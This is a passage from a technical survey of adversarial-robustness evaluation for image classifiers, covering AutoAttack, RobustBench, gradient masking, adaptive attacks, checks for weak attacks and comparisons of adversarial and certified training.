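The third attack, FAB, comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, rather than maximising a loss inside the ball. If that perturbation is no larger than ε, the attack succeeds on that image. FAB uses the gradients of the scores, so a flat cross-entropy loss does not stop it. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong label at a time, again with nine targets, because the original needs too much computation on datasets with many classes.

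The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. It changes a square patch at a random position in the image, keeps the change if it helps the attack, and tries again. It needs only the network's output scores, so it still works when the network's gradients are useless, a problem known as gradient masking. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image. If it fails, that is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because attacks that only query a model generally come with no guarantee of finding one, as Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) note in *Contract And Conquer*.

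### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these models, 49 were deterministic, and AutoAttack gave all but one of them a lower score than the original paper had reported. The score dropped by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

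The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, at a radius of 8/255 or very slightly less. "Free" and "fast" are the training methods of Shafahi and colleagues and of Wong and colleagues, which need less computation. Feature scattering and bilateral training are forms of adversarial training that change how the training attack works. The k-winners network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. The two "new loss" networks were trained with a different loss in place of cross-entropy, one with adversarial training and one without. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

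| Training method | Clean | Published robust score | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| Fast | 83.3 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 |
| Free | 86.1 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 52.0 | 41.5 |
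| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Bilateral | 92.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| k-winners | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| New loss, adversarial training | 80.9 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| New loss only | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

Mądry and colleagues' model and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES model each lost about three points of robust accuracy. For TRADES, changing the kind of attack lowered robust accuracy much more than the extra PGD steps that Zhang and colleagues had tried. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' model fell from 89.6% to 88.5%.

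Most other models trained on strong attacks held up similarly well. Among the ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest AutoAttack scores at 8/255, all based on adversarial training, none lost more than 4.6 points. But some methods described as adversarial training lost far more. Feature scattering lost 24 points and bilateral training 40, and both ended up well below the 2017 model that they had appeared to beat. Two networks trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, rather than with adversarial training, lost less than three points each, though their final scores were below 39%.

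The network trained with the new loss kept 43.5% accuracy when adversarial training was added, about as much as the model of Mądry and colleagues, and none without it. Any robustness the combination had therefore seems to have come from the adversarial training.

Each attack failed badly on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack left the last network in the table at 89.5% accuracy, while two others reduced it to zero, and FAB did not fool the k-winners network on any image. Square Attack did best on that network and matched or beat the others on all nine MNIST models, but it overestimated the robust accuracy of the model of Mądry and colleagues by about nine points. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, staying within 12 points of the best of the four on every model. The DLR attack and FAB scored almost the same on the bilateral network, but the combined score was more than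 two points lower than either because they fooled the network on partly different images.

For the first four networks, the targeted DLR attack alone came within about a quarter of a point of the result of all four attacks combined. The other three attacks are included mainly to test unusual defences.

For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's estimate can be checked against a proven lower bound. Its developers trained it for certification with CROWN-IBP and proved it correct on 93.3% of test digits at radius 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.0%, so AutoAttack overestimated its true robust accuracy by less than one point. Nobody has a useful lower bound for the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, so AutoAttack's error on those could be much larger.

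### RobustBench

A one-off re-test leaves out any defence published after it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a permanent public ranking that held more than 120 evaluations by 2021. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

RobustBench fixes the threat models in advance. The attacker has full access to the network. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as blur and noise, which involve no attacker and are scored by an average.

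To enter a model, developers must publish a paper describing the method and give the organisers the trained weights, which need not be made public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. The ranking also shows any lower score produced by someone else's attack. Developers who withhold the weights can instead submit their own AutoAttack result, which the organisers mark as unverified and may later remove.

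RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels. Gradient attacks learn nothing from them, and attacks without gradients are generally weaker.
- Networks that use randomness when they make a prediction. The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes, and the noise makes standard attacks much less effective.
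- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may discourage some research, but say that no standard test works reliably on such models. The second exclusion also rules out randomized smoothing, and the ranking does not list certified accuracy for any model.

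AutoAttack has a version for randomised networks, which averages 20 gradient computations before each APGD step. Croce and Hein found that it lowered all nine published scores they checked, seven of them by more than 10 points. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used this version to test a network built from simulated oscillators and reported 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The oscillators start in random states, so the network falls under the second exclusion, and Habibi and colleagues caution against comparing their score directly with RobustBench's.

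AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets all the rules. This happened with the k-winners network, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, so it should not beat attacks that have full access to the model unless the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. A warning suggests that the model needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

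*VanillaBench* points out that the ranking also lists no ordinary, non-robust models, so readers can't see from it how much clean accuracy the robust ones have lost.

### Attacking the margin directly

A full AutoAttack run is slow, but a much shorter attack can do nearly as well on adversarially trained networks. Robey and colleagues based one such attack, BETA, on their observation that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss can leave the network's answer correct even when another perturbation would make it wrong.

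With ten labels, any cross-entropy loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can occur with either a right or a wrong answer, and with 1,000 labels the range extends up to 6.9. BETA, which Robey and colleagues also used in training, instead maximises the margin z_j − z_y for each wrong label j and keeps the largest. If that margin is positive, the network's answer is wrong. If the largest possible margin over all wrong labels and all allowed perturbations is zero or less, the image has no adversarial example. So maximising the margin, unlike maximising the cross-entropy loss, is equivalent to looking for an error. The problem is no easier to solve, though, and BETA, which increases the margin by gradient steps, can get stuck like any other attack.

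On a small network trained with ten-step PGD, 40 steps of PGD left 45.9% of test images correctly classified, while BETA left 43.6% using ten steps for each of the nine wrong labels, or 90 in all. Robey and colleagues then ran BETA with 30 steps per label on nine of the best CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Its scores were 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's. The same comparison appears in Robey's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

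BETA needs 270 gradient steps for each image, while an image that withstands all of AutoAttack takes 1,000 steps of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries by Square Attack. BETA's formulation accounts for only part of this reduction. Robey and colleagues also ran targeted APGD with 30 steps, and it did at least as well as BETA on all nine models. Both attacks target each wrong label in turn and measure the margin. The result may not carry over to defences that interfere with gradients. On the k-winners network, even targeted APGD with 100 steps left 32.3% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 20.4%.

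### The cost of a full test

Croce and colleagues timed the complete evaluation of four models on a single V100 graphics card. A small ImageNet network took the least time, 1.6 hours. A mid-sized CIFAR-10 network with 62.8% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours, and one with 78.8% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 threat model took 15.1 hours. Robust models take longer to test because AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds. The results barely varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation below 0.02 points for every model over four repetitions.

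Researchers save time by testing fewer images or running shorter attacks. RobustBench uses a fixed 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For a side experiment on how robustness varies between classes, Croce and colleagues ran only the targeted DLR attack, with three target labels and 20 steps each, and came within half a point of the full result on average.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for existing robust networks, using several shortcuts to run the tests on one graphics card. The tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, and left out the FAB attack. Wang took the lower step count and the omission of FAB from Bartoldson and colleagues. The scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

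Wang argues that this does not affect the comparison, because the old and new versions of each network faced the same attack. That is reasonable for the larger improvements, which reach 5.6 points, but the smallest is only 0.4 points, or ten images out of 2,500. The half-point estimate also comes from the original networks, because only those have RobustBench scores for comparison. Wang says the new layer disrupts gradients, so the tests included extra attacks on smoother substitute models. Shortening the attack could therefore overstate the robustness of the new versions more than that of the old ones, and the size of that difference can't be estimated from the original networks.

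## How robustness tests have failed and how they are checked

When an attack fails on an image, either the network resists every allowed perturbation or the attack missed one that works. Developers have often assumed that the network was robust when the attack had missed a perturbation. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

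### Gradient masking

The simplest case is a step function. Thermometer encoding, a defence published in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the row has a one for each threshold the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

Suppose a classifier has one input x, and its margin is 6.5 minus the number of ones in the encoding of x. At x = 0.66 the margin is 0.5, so the classifier is correct. With a radius of 0.05, an attacker can raise x to 0.71, which adds a seventh one and lowers the margin to −0.5. But small changes around 0.66 don't change the number of ones, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. More steps don't help, and PGD finds the error only if a random start lands above 0.7.

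An attacker who knows about the encoding can get round it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. BPDA runs the real network, including the step function, on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the step function with a smooth one of similar shape, here a straight line that rises by one whenever x rises by 0.1. The margin now appears to fall as x grows, so PGD moves x to 0.71 and finds the error.

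Athalye and colleagues named three forms of masking that a defence's design can cause, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains steps or causes numerical errors. BPDA deals with most of these.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defence makes at each prediction, so the gradient for one draw may not suit the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
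- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that passes the image through a network again and again to clean it. If each of 200 passes halves the gradient, about 10⁻⁶⁰ of it is left, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attacker can search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged, which removes the long computation from the problem.

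Networks can also learn to mask their gradients without any such component, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of images classified correctly at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more typical one nearby. The resizing defence was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

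| Defence | Form of masking | Developers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | Shattered | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 33 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46 | 9 |

Some of the original tests were too weak. One defence switches off neurons at random, and its developers had attacked it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to zero. Another defence resizes images at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible, but that attack succeeded on every image.

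The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues below the claimed figure of about 47%. The other method, cascade adversarial training, also matched its claimed accuracy, but this was only 16% at half the usual radius, where PGD training keeps more than 70%.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did. The attack used in training could not find the perturbations that BPDA finds, so the network never learned to resist them.

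### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

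In their method, the evaluator reads the defence's paper and code and forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail. The evaluator then writes the simplest attack that addresses that cause, usually gradient descent with a new loss, and revises the hypothesis if the attack does not work. When a defence has many parts, attacking one or two of them is often enough. The loss must also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack.

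The developers of the k-winners defence reported that an adversarially trained version had 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores around an image and found that changes of less than 0.1% made the scores jump from one plateau to another, so each gradient was correct only on a tiny plateau. Their final attack therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 18.5% on a network of the same design.

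Another of the 13 defences adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the label scores shift unusually. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. The detector can recognise examples made with PGD, because the classifier is unusually confident about them, and examples from attacks that seek the smallest perturbation, because they lie close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and perturbed the input until its scores matched that image's. When they also averaged over the noise, the classifier mislabelled every adversarial example and the detector flagged none.

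None of AutoAttack's four attacks is designed to match another image's scores, because ordinary classifiers give an attacker no reason to do so. Adding an attack that does would help only until someone proposed a defence with a different weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that fixed attacks also made defences against a different threat, the reconstruction of training data, look much better than they were.

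Later work has weakened Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, the program produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models, and did about as well or slightly better for the rest.

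AI agents can also write such attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that a group of agents together broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of defences from real research code. The language model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Current agents probably do better. Breaking a defence in this benchmark does not prove that the defence is ineffective, because the version attacked may not be the best one. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run.

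### What survival shows

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have succeeded against a weak network.

Suppose that 10% of new defences are robust and that the developers' own attack exposes half of the others. If a defence survives that attack, the chance that it is robust rises only from 10% to 18%. With an attack that exposes 95% of weak defences, the chance rises to 69%. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all survived their developers' tests, which suggests that those tests were nearer the first kind than the second. (The 13 were not a random sample, although Tramèr and colleagues did not pick them for being breakable.)

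Adversarial training has a much better record. Outsiders have attacked it with many different methods since 2017. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) says that, among uncertified defences, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time. A large hidden weakness in the standard method therefore seems unlikely.

However, the result that has survived testing is a score, and attacks still fool Mądry and colleagues' network on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

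The method's good record also does not extend to every variant, as AutoAttack's results for feature scattering and bilateral training showed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that even TRADES can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. Researchers therefore need to test each new network separately and check that the test itself is reliable.

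### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues describe several inexpensive checks.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack stopped too early or tried too few starting points |
| No limit on the perturbation | Accuracy stays above zero | The attack does not work on this network |
| An attack without gradients | It beats the gradient attack | The gradients are misleading |
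| Adversarial examples from another model | They beat the direct attack | The direct attack gets stuck |
| A larger radius | Accuracy stops falling, or the loss jumps about | The attack cannot use the extra room |

Two further signs of masking are a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, and a random search of 100,000 points that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues concede that such signs may not reveal every case.

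Extra steps and restarts would have helped in testing the k-winners network, whose developers had used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) applied this check to a network trained with a variant of TRADES and concluded that the network's gradients are not masked, because more steps and restarts hardly changed its accuracy. This check alone does not establish that, since extra steps also change nothing when the gradient is zero, as in the thermometer example.

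An unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to zero, because an attacker free to change everything can replace the image with a picture of something else. The tests of one of the 13 defences, a classifier built from generative models, failed a version of this check in its developers' paper. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, yet the developers' attacks could not bring accuracy down to zero.

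Random search also seemed to work on this classifier, reducing its MNIST accuracy to below 50% after a few thousand tries. But the classifier's answers were partly random, and it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same image repeatedly was enough to get a wrong answer.

The checks in the third and fourth rows rely on the fact that an attacker with full access can do anything a less informed attacker can. With thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the developers' direct attack had left it at 80%. However, the failure of such transferred examples proves little. Tramèr and colleagues say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

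Developers can also check the gradient. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for ImageNet classifiers, compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by moving each image slightly in ten random directions. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge.

A gradient can match the measured slope and still be useless. In the thermometer example, moving x by 0.01 in either direction changes nothing, so the measured slope is zero, the same as the gradient. Checking the gradient's size catches that case but not the k-winners network, whose gradients are of ordinary size and are correct over very short distances. The defence's developers again ran the check themselves.

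*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) automated part of this work. It proposed six indicators that a program computes while an attack runs, and tested them on more than 15 models. Each indicator is linked to a known failure and its fix.

### Testing the attack on a known weakness

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann and colleagues measure more directly whether an attack would find an adversarial example if there were one, by planting one. For each test image, their procedure is:

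1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation ball and others on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, which makes every boundary point an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. Also run a random search with about as many tries, to see how easy the planted examples are to find.

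The developers' attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test.

If an attack fails the test, its results are not evidence that the defence works, though the defence may still be sound. An attack that passes can find the planted examples but may still miss others. The test needs changes for networks whose last layer is not linear, and for defences that include a detector, which the attack must also evade.

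### Canary audits

Jung and Szyller instead plant mislabelled images, called canaries, in the training data. They choose training images that a reference network places close to a decision boundary and give each the most likely wrong label. After training, the audit runs 20 steps of PGD on each canary that the network has learned to misclassify, to push it back to its true label. Because the audit targets the network's weakest spots, its result is a poor measure of robustness on the average image.

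The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with 1% of the training images relabelled. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.3 | 36.8 | 91.1 |
| MART | 52.7 | 35.5 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 38.7 | 64.3 |

MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. With PGD training, 61% of the learned canaries had already returned to their true labels at radius 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses.

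The two success rates are not directly comparable. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true label, while the audit pushes a mislabelled image back towards it, which is presumably easier because the network has also seen similar images with correct labels. Jung and Szyller's control experiment supports this. They also gave random labels to random images when training with TRADES, and PGD pushed 52% of those the network had learned back to their true labels. So about half of the gap between 38.7% and 64.3% appears even without choosing weak images. This comparison is rough because the network had learned only 18% of the random labels, but 98% of the chosen ones.

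The audit found no violation of a certificate. With randomized smoothing, no attack succeeded within any canary's certified radius. The certificates were weaker for canaries, with an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

### Following the attack step by step

Most tests record only whether PGD eventually succeeded. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 images for each of three small networks. The networks classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at radii 0.1 and 0.2.

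At radius 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%, but their average losses at the end of the recorded attacks were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness, and that the number of attack steps before a network misclassifies an image distinguishes the networks better.

The evidence for this is weak, because the published curves come from attacks at radius 0.1. The two networks scored 73.0% and 75.3% at that radius, so one would expect their loss curves to be similar. About 85% and 89% of the images they classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, so few images failed, and failure times are also of little use for distinguishing the networks.

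The average cosine similarity between the gradients at the first two steps was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one. Unstable gradients are therefore not sufficient evidence that a network is weak, unless masking inflated the second network's score. Durgule tested only with PGD, so a different attack, such as AutoAttack, would help check whether it did.

### Automated screening

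Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need heavy computation. It computes three signals: the average size of the gradient, the gap between attacks with and without access to the network's internals, and how much the gradient changes when noise is added to the image. If at least two exceed their thresholds, the software flags the network. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92% on 12 configurations known to mask gradients.

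A separate score estimates robustness without running an attack. It compares the distance between classes in the network's last hidden layer with the spread within each class. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, its ranking was similar to AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order). It took about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack.

These results do not show that the screen would work on new defences. Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach 92% on the same 12 configurations. Among the ten RobustBench models, the gradient signal flagged only the two least robust. One of them is the "fast" network of Wong and colleagues. AutoAttack put its accuracy only about three points below the published figure, so the flag looks like a false alarm.

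The gradient signal also counts large gradients as a sign of masking, although masking often makes gradients vanish. The one-input thermometer classifier has a gradient of zero, and adding a little noise usually leaves it at zero. Only the gap between the two kinds of attack could reveal the masking, and one signal is not enough for a flag.

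## Accuracy, robustness and cost compared

To choose between adversarial and certified training, a developer needs to compare networks of both kinds, trained on the same images and tested in the same way. Papers on certified training usually report certified accuracy, while papers on adversarial training report accuracy under attack, and the two scores are not directly comparable. But certified networks can be attacked too, so the developer can compare both kinds by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

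### A controlled comparison from 2023

De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using one basic architecture per dataset. They compared ten-step adversarial training with four certified methods: the parallel-line bounds of Wong and Kolter, IBP, CROWN-IBP, and Fast-IBP, a version of IBP with a much shorter schedule. The table gives the largest gaps they report between adversarial training and the best certified method, in percentage points.

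| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy gap | AutoAttack accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 (ℓ2 only) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | 25 | 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | 35 | 20 |

Adversarial training did better than certified defences in every comparison except MNIST under the ℓ∞ threat model, where the best certified network was slightly more robust. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* argues similarly and reports that certified defences also do worse on fairness.

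The radii are small. The ℓ2 radii were kept small because certified training gave useless networks at larger radii. Under ℓ2, and on CIFAR-10 at the small ℓ∞ radius, training with the tight parallel-line bounds gave better networks than training with the looser IBP bounds. So the finding that looser bounds give better networks does not hold for every threat model.

The study has two limitations as evidence about certified training today. AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of the adversarially trained networks, so the true robustness gap could be smaller than the one in the table. The gap in clean accuracy is unaffected. The study also left out the hybrid methods, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, which lose much less accuracy than pure IBP training.

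### What widens the gap

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which certified training falls furthest behind. They couldn't move the classes closer together in a photographic dataset like CIFAR-10, so they also used artificial data consisting of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, each labelled by the sphere it lies on.

In the basic version, the spheres were 20 units apart and the attacker could move a point by at most 5, so a boundary halfway between the spheres would resist every attack. Adversarial training came much closer to such a boundary than training with the parallel-line bounds did. Three changes increased the difference between the two methods.

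The first was a larger perturbation radius, which hurts both methods but hurt certified training more, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10. Moving the spheres closer together also widened the gap, up to 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 in robust accuracy.

The last factor was the direction of the allowed perturbations. De Bartolomeis and colleagues restricted the attacker to a few randomly chosen directions at right angles to each other, then added more. The maximum distance stayed the same, but each added direction made it more likely that at least one led almost straight to the boundary. The gap grew to 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy on the spheres, and to 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10. These robust accuracies do not depend on the quality of an attack, because a program can search along each allowed line.

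### The role of unstable neurons

They attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to unstable neurons, the ReLUs for which the bounds are loose. When a network has many of them, the set of outputs that the bound allows may cross the decision boundary even though no real input produces such an output. Training then guards against outputs that can't occur, which makes the network less accurate.

All three factors raised the number of unstable neurons during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that a larger radius or a narrower space between the classes requires a boundary with more bends, which in a ReLU network means more neurons switching on or off near the data. The evidence is correlational because, as they point out, nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else about a network fixed.

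In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replaced some of the most influential unstable ReLUs in adversarially trained networks with linear functions, which a verifier does not have to approximate. They then trained the networks further. In their largest CIFAR-10 network, the share of unstable neurons fell from 17.3% to 1.2%, and the share of test images that a verifier could prove safe at radius 2/255 rose from 0.2% to 51.4%.

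With this change, clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.9%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 74.1% to 55.8%. The method also penalised unstable neurons and removed small weights, so the linear functions do not account for the whole effect. Still, the experiment supports the view that unstable neurons are the reason adversarially trained networks are so hard to verify.

Larger networks are also harder to verify. Before any changes, three of Han and Kim's adversarially trained networks had nearly the same share of unstable neurons, about 17%. With 300 seconds per image, the verifier proved 36.7% of test images safe on the smallest network, 1.5% on a larger one and 0.2% on the largest. Developers can therefore sometimes prove a useful number of images safe with adversarial training alone, but only on small networks, which are less accurate.

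### The same network trained both ways

The 2026 results of Melis and colleagues show how far newer certified methods have narrowed the gap. In their hybrid method, AD-CERT, a student network learns to match an adversarially trained teacher, while an IBP term in the loss keeps the student easy to verify. Teacher and student share the same seven-layer architecture and training images. All figures are percentages.

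| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | AutoAttack, teacher | AutoAttack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

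The teachers have no certified column because they are the five PGD-trained networks on which the verifier could not prove a single image safe.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 19.9 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.3 points lower. But the student's true robust accuracy is known to within a point, between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%, although the good record of adversarial training in outside tests suggests that it is not far below that.

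The loss of clean accuracy is therefore the larger drawback. It is also the one users would notice, since it affects every input and not just attacked ones. The drawbacks are smaller at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, and they almost disappear on MNIST.

Even the 5.3 points depend on how long the teacher was trained. The teacher in the table was trained for 30 epochs. Melis and colleagues also trained a PGD teacher for 240 epochs, and it scored only 35.93% against AutoAttack, slightly below the certified student in the table, probably because of robust overfitting. When both kinds of training use the same long schedule, certified training can therefore be the more robust of the two at 8/255.

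SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, comes even closer to the teacher at this radius. Its certified accuracy is 40.39%, only 1.6 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is 54.84%.

### The gap between the best published scores

The gap looks much wider if you compare only the best published scores. The largest adversarial training runs, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reached about 74% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while SortNet's certified figure is about 40%.

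The experiments behind these numbers differ in much more than the choice between an attack and a bound. Bartoldson and colleagues used far larger networks, large sets of synthetic images and much more computation. When Melis and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same, the gap shrank from 34 points to about 5. Most of the rest seems to come from scale.

Certified training might not catch up with adversarial training even with the same resources. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) added images from a diffusion model to certified training, which raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by only about 1.4 points.

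Deeper networks are a further obstacle, because IBP's intervals grow from layer to layer. De Palma and colleagues compared an 18-layer residual network, a common choice in work on adversarial training, with the shallow networks used in certified training. Before any training, the deeper network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times as large, and they could not apply pure IBP training to it directly. Adversarial training does not have this problem. The comparison with 74% is therefore an unfair test of the two training losses, but it does reflect a practical advantage of adversarial training, which developers know how to improve by scaling it up.

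### Where IBP training is more robust

De Palma and colleagues found exceptions to the usual view that certified training makes networks easier to verify at the expense of empirical robustness. They trained a seven-layer network with several methods for 160 epochs and measured its accuracy against AutoAttack. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent. In the cost column, one ordinary training step is 1.

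| Training | Cost per step | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
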